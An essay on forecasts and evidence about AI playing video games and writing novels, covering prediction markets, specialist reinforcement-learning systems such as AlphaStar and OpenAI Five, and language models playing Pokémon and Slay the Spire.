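In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of its probability. On Manifold, where people mostly trade with play money, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether an AI in 2028 will match people at randomly chosen games with no practice. His question, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games...*, stood at 47% on 19 April 2026.

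The AI must succeed at a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Its programmers get days rather than months to connect it to a game, and the AI gets no practice beforehand. It has to start at least as well as an amateur who hasn't practised either, which may be very badly. It must then improve at a rate not too far from the amateur's, though ten times slower is acceptable. If a person becomes competent at a flight simulator in two hours, the AI could take about twenty. It can fail at some games as long as it succeeds more than half the time.

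Alexander's question tests fast learning with a fairly low bar, which is far from general superhuman play. The bet's game task is harder in most respects, since it covers almost any new game, has an earlier deadline and includes original puzzles. It is easier in one way, because the system may spend hours learning before anyone judges it. A trader who thinks 47% is about right for Alexander's question should probably give the bet's game task a lower chance.

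Traders have noticed several gaps in the criteria. One asked whether the game has to run in real time or can wait while the AI thinks. Another asked whether the harness may supply a list of enemy coordinates or the AI has to read the screen as a player would. A third suspected that the harness could include an aimbot, a program that aims weapons automatically. A fourth pointed out that "over 50%" depends heavily on the pool of games, because many titles on Steam, an online shop, are visual novels with almost no gameplay.

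These conditions could easily decide the outcome. In April 2026 one trader who favoured "yes" thought that current Claude models could arguably already match amateurs on random games if reaction time didn't matter. Three AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 posted an estimate of 30–40% and named real-time play in shooters and flight simulators as probably the hardest part. Some of the uncertainty in the 47% is therefore about which rules Alexander will apply, and knowing more about AI would not remove it.

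### Markets on AI-written books

Forecasting questions about AI-written books differ in how good the book must be and whether it must sell. Two Metaculus questions, *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times...* (2020) and *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times...* (2022), concern actual sales. Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book by end of 2028?* links to several similar markets, and AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold.

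| Question | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can write a passable novel before 2028 | 75% | Manifold, April 2026 |
| AI generates a high-quality novel from a prompt by January 2028 | 51% | AI Digest, June 2026 |
| A language model's book reaches the New York Times list before 2030 | 60% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| First AI-generated book on the New York Times list | 25 October 2029 | Metaculus, August 2025 |
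| At least five purely AI-written books on the fiction list before 2031 | 39% | Manifold, April 2026 |
| AI-written books on the fiction list by January 2031 | 59% | AI Digest, June 2026 |

The two forecasts about quality are consistent, with a passable novel more likely than a high-quality one by about the same date. Whoever settles these questions will have considerable discretion over what counts as "passable" or "high-quality". The forecasts for the fiction list are harder to reconcile. AI Digest's short label doesn't give the number of books required, so its 59% could be for an easier question than Manifold's 39%. It could also be from the same market two months later, in which case the probability rose by 20 points.

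Metaculus users expect an AI bestseller sooner than the researchers in the earlier surveys did. Their estimate is October 2029, about five years before the 2034 date from the 2019 survey. But the Metaculus users had more information, because they had seen several more years of language models.

A bestseller question also depends on who is credited as the author. The Manifold question about an AI agent excludes any AI-assisted book credited to a human. A largely machine-written thriller published under a person's name could therefore top the list without changing the market's answer from "no". A low probability on such a question would be weak evidence that AI can't write a novel people want to read.

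One of these markets, Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI make the NYT...*, had a deadline of the end of 2025 and resolved to no. Its probability had earlier been 43%, which shows that traders took the possibility of an early AI bestseller seriously, though a single miss at 43% is no sign of bad forecasting.

### Two statements from inside the laboratories

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (May 2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought it more likely than not that neural networks would write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books by the end of 2025. He also expected the best humans to remain better at writing novels.

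The deadline has passed, but Ngo didn't define "publishable". A reader could reasonably judge the prediction right or wrong, depending on whether the word means good enough for a publisher to buy or only good enough to sell online.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) partly as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and gave writing extremely good novels as one example of what it could do. He thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so it's a mistake to quote him as having predicted such novels for 2026.

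Anthropic was more definite in 2025. In a statement included in Taylor's collection, it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The quoted abilities also include using any interface available to a person doing digital work and reasoning through tasks for days or weeks. They don't include writing fiction, so a system could meet that description and still be a mediocre novelist.

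### How well forecasters predicted 2025

Taylor found that the collection's predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated what AI would be able to do. For instance, Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a prediction Taylor graded as mostly false. Taylor also warned of a selection effect, because people who make memorable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

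A survey with fixed questions avoids much of this problem. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest collected 421 people's forecasts for the end of that year, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, then analysed. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher whose later predictions include one about video games, came third.

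| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
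| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters underestimated progress in cybersecurity and computer use, and somewhat overestimated it in software repair. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what the median forecaster expected. Forecasters who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the 2025 results give little help in choosing between their longer-range views.

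None of the survey's questions concerned video games or novels. The survey gives some reason to trust year-ahead forecasts for a game benchmark with a steady record of published scores, but novels have no comparable scores to extrapolate. An AI bestseller also depends on publishers and the public, and these forecasters missed by a wide margin on revenue and public opinion. They forecast only about a year ahead, whereas a forecast made now for the end of 2030 has to cover four years.

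## Systems trained to master a single game

Between 2019 and 2022, specialist systems beat strong human players at several very different video games. The best known are Agent57 (57 Atari games), AlphaStar (StarCraft II), OpenAI Five (Dota 2) and Gran Turismo Sophy (a racing simulator). All four used reinforcement learning, but they differed in where the reward came from, which opponents they practised against and how much of the game they covered.

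### Agent57 and the Atari games

Researchers have long used 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, as a standard test of reinforcement learning. By 2019 the best programs, including MuZero and R2D2, beat the usual human benchmark on 51 or 52 of the games but learned almost nothing on some of the others. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the benchmark on all 57.

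An Atari game supplies its own reward, the score, but in some games the score is hard to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to score any points, so early random play gives a program nothing to learn from. Skiing adds five seconds for each missed gate but gives the reward only at the end of the run, so the program can't easily tell which of its many actions added to its time.

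To encourage exploration, Agent57 adds a bonus for novelty:

total reward = game score + β × novelty

The novelty term is high when the screen differs from those the program has encountered, both in the current game and over its whole training. The program learns 32 policies, each with its own β, so some explore widely while others go for points. Each policy also has a discount, which sets how much distant rewards count. A reward 1,000 actions away keeps almost none of its value with a discount of 0.99 but about 90% with 0.9999, and the higher discount makes games like Skiing learnable.

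At the start of each training game, a small selection program picks one of the 32 policies, which plays until the game ends. The neural network then uses the recorded play to improve its predictions of how much reward will follow each action. The selection program more often picks the policies with the best game scores, without counting the novelty bonus.

Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames (screen images), but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. It started from scratch on each game, so the result was 57 players, trained separately with the same method and settings.

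The human benchmark is modest, and how modest depends on the game. Researchers usually report a normalised score:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A result of 100% matches the human score. In Skiing, the human score was so good that a perfect run would reach only 108%. In Beam Rider, MuZero reached 27,469%, so passing 100% there is weak evidence that a program could beat an excellent player. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may underestimate what people can do, and that every program at the time was far from perfect play in some games. They also used each game's best average score from any point in training, which overstates the program's performance if its scores fluctuate.

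Later programs needed much less practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes one called MEME, which scored higher in Asterix and Asteroids after 200 million frames (still 39 days of continuous play) than Agent57 had after 90 billion. In Alien, however, MEME had only a third of Agent57's score even after a billion frames.

### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This reward matches the aim of the game, but it's very hard to learn from because AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ actions at each step and makes thousands of choices in a match. A program that tried actions at random would almost never build an air force and use it well, so it would have little chance of learning that air forces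 can win.

Learning from human games made the problem manageable. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. During reinforcement learning, it sometimes received extra reward for following a human player's strategy, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units, and it was penalized for straying from the policy learned by imitation. In a simplified experiment, a version with no human data reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. A version that made full use of the human data reached 1,540.

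AlphaStar also needed good opponents. In self-play, a program practises against copies of itself. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the program can keep switching to whatever beats its latest version without getting stronger overall. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained 12 programs together in a league, which also kept frozen copies of earlier versions.

Three of the 12 were main agents, one for each of StarCraft's playable races. A main agent played about a third of its games by self-play and half against past members of the league, with more games against the members it found hardest to beat. (The remaining games were mostly against opponents it could no longer beat.) If w is the agent's win rate against an opponent, that opponent's weight in the draw is:

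weight = (1 − w)^p

If p is 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, and one it beats half the time has a weight of 0.25. The agent then plays the second opponent 25 times as often as the first, and never plays one it always beats.

The other nine programs were exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses. Three played against the main agents, and six looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole. When an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league for the main agents to practise against. The exploiter could then go back to the imitation stage and look for another weakness. After 44 days the league had nearly 900 members.

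In the 2019 test, AlphaStar could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It had to move a camera around the map, and about 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. It kept some advantages, such as more accurate targeting outside the camera's view. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO, thought the conditions were very fair, but he was on the research team.

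Google DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had played on the same maps as human players. It used four of the seven maps then in use, because the game's maker had changed the selection a few weeks earlier. Human players could also limit themselves to four.

The final version of AlphaStar played 30 ranked games with each race, against people who had agreed to join the experiment. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, while TLO's was about 6,336. By the game's rating formula, AlphaStar would beat TLO in about 46% of games with its best race and 19% with its worst, so its play was not superhuman.

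The test also gave people little chance to study AlphaStar. It played under anonymous accounts, and the team stopped an earlier round of testing after players identified it. Vinyals and colleagues say that the ratings don't directly measure whether opponents could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The league was supposed to remove such weaknesses, but its exploiter agents could expose only the ones they happened to learn to attack.

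### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero and each team tries to destroy the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made some 20,000 decisions for each of its heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward that OpenAI's researchers designed from their knowledge of the game. The reward counted victory as well as events during the match, such as deaths and the collection of resources. The researchers subtracted the opposing team's reward, so the program gained nothing from events that helped both sides equally.

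OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with a copy of the same neural network controlling each of its five heroes. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, which made it less likely to forget how to beat them. After about every 34 seconds of play, the machines running the games sent data to a central group of processors. Those processors adjusted the network to make rewarding actions more likely, and the games began using the new version about a minute later. Speed mattered because training on data even a few minutes old slowed learning significantly.

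Training took 180 days, spread over ten months. The system usually learned from about 2 million frames every two seconds. If these are frames of the game, which runs at 30 frames a second, it trained on about 16,000 years of play.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, defeating OG 2–0. Two games are a small sample, since a team exactly as good as OG would win both a quarter of the time. Later that month OpenAI let the public play against the system, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins the human team left before the end, sometimes before the fighting started. It won 99% of the remaining games.

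The 42 defeats came against 29 teams, so at least one team beat the system more than once. OpenAI had opened it to the public partly to find out whether creative players could exploit it. Some players clearly could win, but the number of defeats doesn't show whether they had found a weakness they could exploit reliably.

OpenAI Five was superhuman only at a reduced version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which allowed 6,188 teams of five instead of about 168 million. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities.

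At each step, the system received about 16,000 numbers describing the game all at once, while a person has to click around the map to see different parts of it. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people, although OpenAI found no reliable figures for professional players.

More engineering effort might have removed some of these limits. After the match, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch, and within two months it was winning over 98% of games against the version that had beaten the champions. The researchers also believed that the system would have played better if it had learned the scripted decisions. They said less about how it would handle the other hundred heroes, and no match tested that.

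### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a program that Sony built for its racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy was rewarded for progress around the track and penalized for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. This was enough for fast laps but not for racing, because a program rewarded only for progress could follow a fast opponent and avoid the risk of a crash. The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it.

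Racing also has rules of conduct, and human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision. When the team tried to turn those judgements into precise penalties, GT Sophy drove far too aggressively, so for the final races they penalised it for every collision, whoever was at fault.

Pure self-play failed here because copies of GT Sophy brake at almost exactly the right moment, while people sometimes brake early. A program that has raced only against itself will run into the back of them, a problem that doesn't arise in chess. The team therefore added older versions of GT Sophy and the game's slower built-in drivers as opponents. A retired competitive player also identified the situations most likely to decide a race on each track, and the team set these up for practice. One was using the reduced air resistance behind another car to overtake, a chance that may not arise in a whole race.

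Like the other systems, GT Sophy learned by playing, storing the results and updating its network. It trained on real PlayStation consoles, which can't run the game faster than normal, but with 20 cars on each of ten consoles it collected 4,800 hours of driving a day. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It needed at least nine more days, and more than 45,000 hours of driving, before its lap times stopped improving.

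We can compare this with a human career. Suppose a professional practises eight hours a day, six days a week, for 50 weeks a year:

8 × 6 × 50 = 2,400 hours a year, and 45,000 / 2,400 ≈ 19 years

These working hours are an assumption, probably a generous one. The real gap in experience is wider, because GT Sophy's lap times came from training on one track with one car, and a professional has to prepare for many. A professional who spent ten years at this pace, with the time divided equally among 50 combinations of car and track, would practice each for 480 hours. GT Sophy would have had more than 90 times as much practice on its one combination.

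In July 2021 the program raced against the clock, with a top human driver for comparison on each track.

| Track | Human driver | Human's best lap (seconds) | GT Sophy's lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

Head-to-head racing is harder because other cars get in the way. The Decoder reported that GT Sophy competed against four of the world's best drivers in July and October 2021. In the three races that Wurman and colleagues chart, four GT Sophy cars took first and second place every time and outscored the human team by 104 points to 52.

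GT Sophy received a map of the track and the exact position and speed of nearby cars, so it did not have to work from images of the road. It updated its steering and speed ten times a second, which the team argues gave it no advantage over professionals. Wurman and colleagues concede that it lacked strategic sense, and the results cover only three combinations of car and track. One referee, in Nature's *Peer Review File*, called the results impressive but doubted that they were general or novel enough for the journal. The doubt about generality seems fair, although driving better than champions on those tracks is clearly superhuman play.

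### The Grok 5 challenge

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match in League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. Grok 5, the next major model from his company xAI, would play the world champions T1 in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*. It would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a professional. T1 replied that they were ready. Their best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December that he believed his team would win.

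These conditions are harder than those of 2019, mainly because of the camera. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar received the game's state as data, but Grok 5 would have to find small figures in a crowded fight, and misidentifying one could ruin a good plan. Training also takes more computing power. OpenAI decided against using screen images for Dota 2 because rendering every frame of the training games would have multiplied the computation required.

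The speed limit would rule out the bursts of precise commands that helped the early version of AlphaStar in combat. Grok 5 might also struggle to be fast enough, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in games that kept running while it thought. xAI could train a smaller, faster network to handle the controls, but the match would then test that network at least as much as Grok.

The published conditions don't specify how much Grok 5 may practise. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a Business Insider report that in late 2025 xAI had a dedicated team teaching Grok to play League of Legends. A win after months of such training would be the most impressive example yet of mastering a single game, but it would be much weaker evidence of general ability than a win after a few hours of practice.

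By mid-November 2026, xAI had not released Grok 5, and no match appears to have been played or scheduled. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 5 should surpass a leading competitor within "2 or 3 months" (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). That points to early 2027, so a match in 2026 looks very unlikely. The delay doesn't show that the task is beyond current AI, because xAI may have had other priorities and nobody has reported a failed attempt.

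### Why mastering one game at a time is not enough

The methods behind these systems are fairly general. OpenAI's researchers expected theirs to work on any continuous game between two opposing teams, as long as they could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. That condition rules out many games. A company usually needs the maker's help to run a commercial game on that scale or to get its data in a convenient form. Many games also have no score and no opponent, so somebody would have to decide what to reward.

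Even with access to the game, each success depended on work that doesn't carry over to another game. OpenAI wrote a reward for Dota 2, and Sony's team needed track maps and an expert's list of important racing situations. AlphaStar needed a large collection of human replays, which a new game wouldn't have. Agent57 required the least preparation for each game, but it was measured against the modest Atari benchmark, and some games took it decades' worth of play.

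Games also change after release. An update to Dota 2 arrived shortly before the match with OG, and OpenAI switched to the new version with only eight days left. It could do this because it had developed ways to carry a trained network over to a changed game. These methods worked because most of the game stayed the same, and OpenAI didn't use them to move from Dota 2 to a different game.

A laboratory that relies on specialists would have no player for a newly released game, even if money and automation removed most of this work and let it produce a champion for any game on request, which is the best argument for continuing with specialists. A person could start playing the new game at once, using skills from other games, while a new specialist would have to begin with random actions or wait for people to record their play. None of the four systems had to carry skill from one game to another.

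## Language models playing Pokémon and Slay the Spire

A general-purpose language model can attempt a game that nobody has trained it to play. Its training text covers games and their strategies, so, unlike a new specialist system, it doesn't have to begin with random actions. The best-known attempts are at Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which players train creatures to fight, and Slay the Spire, a single-player card game. Both suit language models because they mostly wait for the player to act.

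### How a language model plays

At each step, the harness sends the model a screenshot or a written description of the game, along with instructions and the model's earlier notes. The model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, such as pressing a button or playing a card. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result.

A Pokémon game takes tens of hours, so a full record of play would soon exceed the model's context window. The harness drops or condenses older messages, and the model has to write down whatever it will need later.

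Two public experiments made this setup well known in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Plays Pokémon gave Claude models screenshots, a place for notes and tools for pressing buttons. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built a more helpful harness for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a text map of the areas Gemini had explored and separate copies of the model for finding routes and solving puzzles. *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, reports that Gemini cleared the game in 406.5 hours over two attempts. Claude didn't finish a Pokémon game until 2026. This is weak evidence that Gemini was the better player, because its harness handled some of the memory and navigation.

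A harness can also spare the model from reading the screen. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes a weekend project by a researcher who works on AI for accelerator physics. The software presented every decision as structured text listing the player's health and cards, the enemies' announced moves and the map. Claude could keep two sets of notes, one for the current attempt and one that carried over to the next.

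The notes varied widely in quality. Claude Opus 4.6 recorded accurate attack patterns for enemies it had met. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded that not using a certain card on turn 5 had been a mistake, which didn't help in later games. Sonnet's notes also mentioned items it had owned, and Opus later played as if it owned them too. Neither model wrote down an obvious lesson about the reward screen. After each battle, Claude opened the offer of new cards, declined it, returned to the list of rewards and opened the same offer again, dozens of times.

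AgenticSTS, a harness from Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others, does more of this work for the model. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* explains that the harness builds a new prompt for each decision instead of keeping a growing record of the conversation. Each prompt contains fixed instructions, the legal actions, relevant rules, summaries of earlier attempts and tactical advice for the situation. At the easiest setting, the model won three of ten attempts without the memory layers and six of ten with the tactical advice, a difference that luck could easily explain with so few attempts. When people write the advice by hand, the results also partly reflect their skill.

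In a bot for the poker-like game Balatro, GPT-6 Astra makes the strategic decisions, Python programs do the arithmetic, and a separate tool supplies the game state and checks that each move is legal. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot* reports that the bot has repeatedly beaten what many players consider the game's hardest combination of deck and difficulty. Its creator, Jacopo Attolini, first claimed that it did so reliably but then conceded that "reliably" might be too strong a word. The wins don't show how well Astra would play if it had to read the screen and do the arithmetic itself.

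### The Pokémon runs of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, published ten predictions about what AI would do that year. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). For each of five subjects, she had chosen an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of doing. She calls a prediction "falsified" when AI has done the task, even if she had thought success likely.

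In the easier game task, AI had to match or beat a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly difficult game. Cotra ruled out special fine-tuning and any harness that gave more help than Claude Plays Pokémon did.

She counts this task as done. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed, a remake of Red, in about 50 hours of play.

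Opus 4.7's run wouldn't be enough by itself, because few children would need months of continuous play. Cotra's verdict therefore depends on Fable's run, which she thinks took a time not very far from a typical ten-year-old's. That seems reasonable for a game of this length, but she gives no figures for children and doesn't describe Fable's harness, so it is hard to check whether the run met her condition. She also reports both runs second-hand, and she delegated much of the scoring to AI models, including Fable.

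### A child's brain and a model's tokens

Cotra argues that a comparison of hours is unfair to Claude because a child has a much bigger brain. She assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A frontier model performs perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, a word or fragment of a word that it reads or writes. On these figures, 50 hours of a child's play equals 450 million tokens:

50 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

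1.8 × 10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹¹) = 4.5 × 10⁸ tokens

To use as much computation as the child, Fable would have had to process 2,500 tokens a second for 50 hours. Large models write far more slowly than that, so if we count only the text Fable wrote, Cotra is probably right that it used less than the child.

Counting the tokens the model reads could reverse the result, because it processes its instructions, notes and recent history again before each action. A model that took 112,000 steps, as Opus 4.7 did, and processed 50,000 tokens at each would process 5.6 billion tokens in total, about 12 times the child's allowance. Developers can avoid most of this repetition by storing earlier results. Cotra gives no token count for either run, so her conclusion that Claude was significantly more efficient is plausible but unproven. Her conclusion also depends on a very rough estimate of the brain's computing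 speed. If the brain performs only 10¹⁴ operations a second, the child's allowance falls to 45 million tokens.

The comparison also leaves out everything that the two players learned beforehand. A ten-year-old has lived for about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, which comes to 3.2 × 10²³ operations at Cotra's rate. Training a model takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running it. If Anthropic trained Fable on 10 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the training took:

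3 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly 40 times the computation of the child's whole life, and some of the training text was probably about Pokémon.

Cotra is mainly interested in games as a test of how much an agent can learn over several hours of play. Computation is a fair measure of the resources needed to finish a game, but a model that already knew the route could finish with little computation and without learning much. The forecast doesn't depend on this argument, since it was only about how well the AI would play.

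### How quickly models reach the first badge

SpeedrunBench, a benchmark by Fujinuma and colleagues, measures how quickly a model reaches a goal, because two players who both finish a game can still differ greatly in skill. It measures time in frames, at about 60 a second. In Pokémon Blue, the goal was the first gym badge.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
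| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

Frames measure time inside the game, so these totals probably exclude the time a model spends thinking between actions. Opus 5 lost a good deal of time recovering after its whole team was defeated twice.

The record is a high standard because speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, have refined their routes over decades. A child playing for the first time might well need more than 44 minutes, so Opus 5's result is compatible with Cotra's verdict on the ten-year-old. It is still far from superhuman play.

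The benchmark also tests whether models can improve a recorded run without seeing the screen. A model edits the list of button presses, the game replays the new version, and the model receives the frame count. Fujinuma and colleagues allowed 200 rounds. Starting from Opus 5's Pokémon run, the open-weight model Kimi K3 cut the time by 24.4%. A large part of the gain came from avoiding one of the two defeats. The improved run takes about 121,000 frames, still three times the record.

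Models came much closer on short levels. GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, nearly matched the human record for the first level of Super Mario Land when it could test up to 200 versions per round. The starting point also mattered a lot. On a level of SuperTux, a free game similar to Super Mario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the end in 1,844 frames when it had to find its own route. When it started from a slow run by GPT-5.6 Sol, it kept most of that run's mistakes and took 9,428 frames.

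An expert recording left much less room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened a nearly perfect 18,834-frame run through all of Super Mario Bros. by three frames. Results like these come from replaying the same game hundreds or thousands of times, which is more like training a specialist system than like a person picking up a new game.

### Slay the Spire and the harder forecast

In Slay the Spire, the player fights through three acts with a deck of cards, adding cards along the way. Each attempt, called a run, ends in a win or a loss. A run takes several hundred decisions, and the effect of an early choice may not show until the final boss. Players can raise the difficulty through "Ascension" levels, which go from 0 to 10 in the sequel, Slay the Spire 2.

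Cotra's harder game task was to win at the sequel about as often as a top player who has played it for 50 hours. The AI had to use a generic harness, without fine-tuning for the game or training on guides to it, and could practise for about as long as the human. The sequel came out only in March 2026, so in January a model could have memorised little about it.

In the weekend project with Claude, an early attempt, the models played four runs as one of the new characters and never beat the first act's boss. In August, Cotra judged that AI hadn't yet done the task. She pointed out that AgenticSTS used a harness built for this game, and that it had won six of ten runs at level 0 but none of 21 at level 2. The Decoder reports that versions of the agent that kept learning between runs reached levels 6 to 8. Cotra thought the agent had probably practiced less than her forecast allowed, but that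 more practice probably wouldn't have brought it up to a top player's level.

On 14 October 2026, Epoch AI published SpireClimb, a benchmark by Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen that covers Slay the Spire and its sequel. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models, which could barely beat the game months earlier, now win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

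These win rates are easier to judge beside those of people and specialist systems. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist system for the sequel and compares it with runs uploaded by players of all abilities. A programmer known as 8e9f built a specialist system for the original game and, in *Amber Eye*, describes its play as close to top-level.

| Player | Game and difficulty | Runs won |
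|---|---|---|
| People, according to the developers | Sequel, easiest | 16% |
| AgenticSTS with tactical advice | Sequel, easiest | 6 of 10 |
| Frontier models in SpireClimb | Easiest | Over 90% |
| Frontier models in SpireClimb | Hardest | Up to 20% |
| People, uploaded runs | Sequel, hardest | 11–20% |
| AlphaDefect | Sequel, hardest | 62–77% |
| AlphaDefect with search | Sequel, hardest | 68–80% |
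| Amber Eye, one character | Original, hardest | 90 of 100 |

People seem to win about as often at the hardest setting as at the easiest, probably because the two groups of players differ. The 16% includes beginners, whereas people who play at the hardest setting and upload their results are likely to be fairly committed. A language model that wins 20% of runs at the hardest setting does about as well as the average for these players, which is respectable.

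Chen and colleagues write that the best frontier language models win up to 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting when they play through a computer-use harness, which lets a model operate a computer much as a person would. Newer models or a different way of playing could account for the gap between 20% and 35%. Even 35% is only about half of AlphaDefect's win rate.

### Has AI reached a top player's level?

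It is hard to say exactly what Cotra's forecast requires, because she didn't choose a difficulty setting and there seems to be no published win rate for top players after 50 hours. Her description of the player could also mean either a talented newcomer with 50 hours in total or an expert at the original game with 50 hours on the sequel, who would be much harder to match. According to the newsletter Bayjinger, the sequel's strongest players often mention having spent a thousand hours on the original and think their experience transfers directly.

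On the easiest setting, language models may already be close to the required level. Cotra thought that a top player would win much more than 60% of runs, and a model that wins over 90% has little room to improve.

Language models are probably still well short of top-level play at the hardest setting. AlphaDefect shows that good decisions can win most runs at that setting with only the information a human player has. In the original game, a specialist needed to win 90% of its runs at the hardest setting to approach top-level play. A top player of the sequel would very likely win more than 20% or 35% of runs, even after only 50 hours. The hardest setting also best separates good players from excellent ones, so the fairest reading is that AI hadn't done the harder task by early December 2026.

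The specialist programs can't satisfy the forecast, however often they win, because they train on far more games than a person plays. AlphaDefect uses reinforcement learning to train a separate neural network for each character, on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions. Chen and colleagues say that a run with one of the characters takes about 800 decisions, so even the smallest total equals about 1.6 million runs. If a run takes an hour, a person with 50 hours of practice has played 50 runs. Amber Eye played about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer.

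AlphaDefect's performance also depends heavily on the form of the information it receives. Its harness identifies every card and enemy for the network and calculates the immediate consequences of a move, such as the damage a card will do. In tests with one character, a network that wasn't given the identities of the cards and enemies won no runs, and removing the calculations lowered the win rate by 8.3 percentage points. AlphaDefect performed about as well in the released game as in testing. It won 645 of 866 runs on a public livestream, compared with the 642.5 that its earlier results implied.

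### How much the models already knew

Players have published Pokémon guides since the 1990s, and language models have almost certainly trained on many of them. A model that finishes the game may be recalling a walkthrough instead of working out what to do. Models sometimes apply such knowledge to the wrong game, which suggests that they do rely on it. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of Pokémon and expected to need tea where the game required soda.

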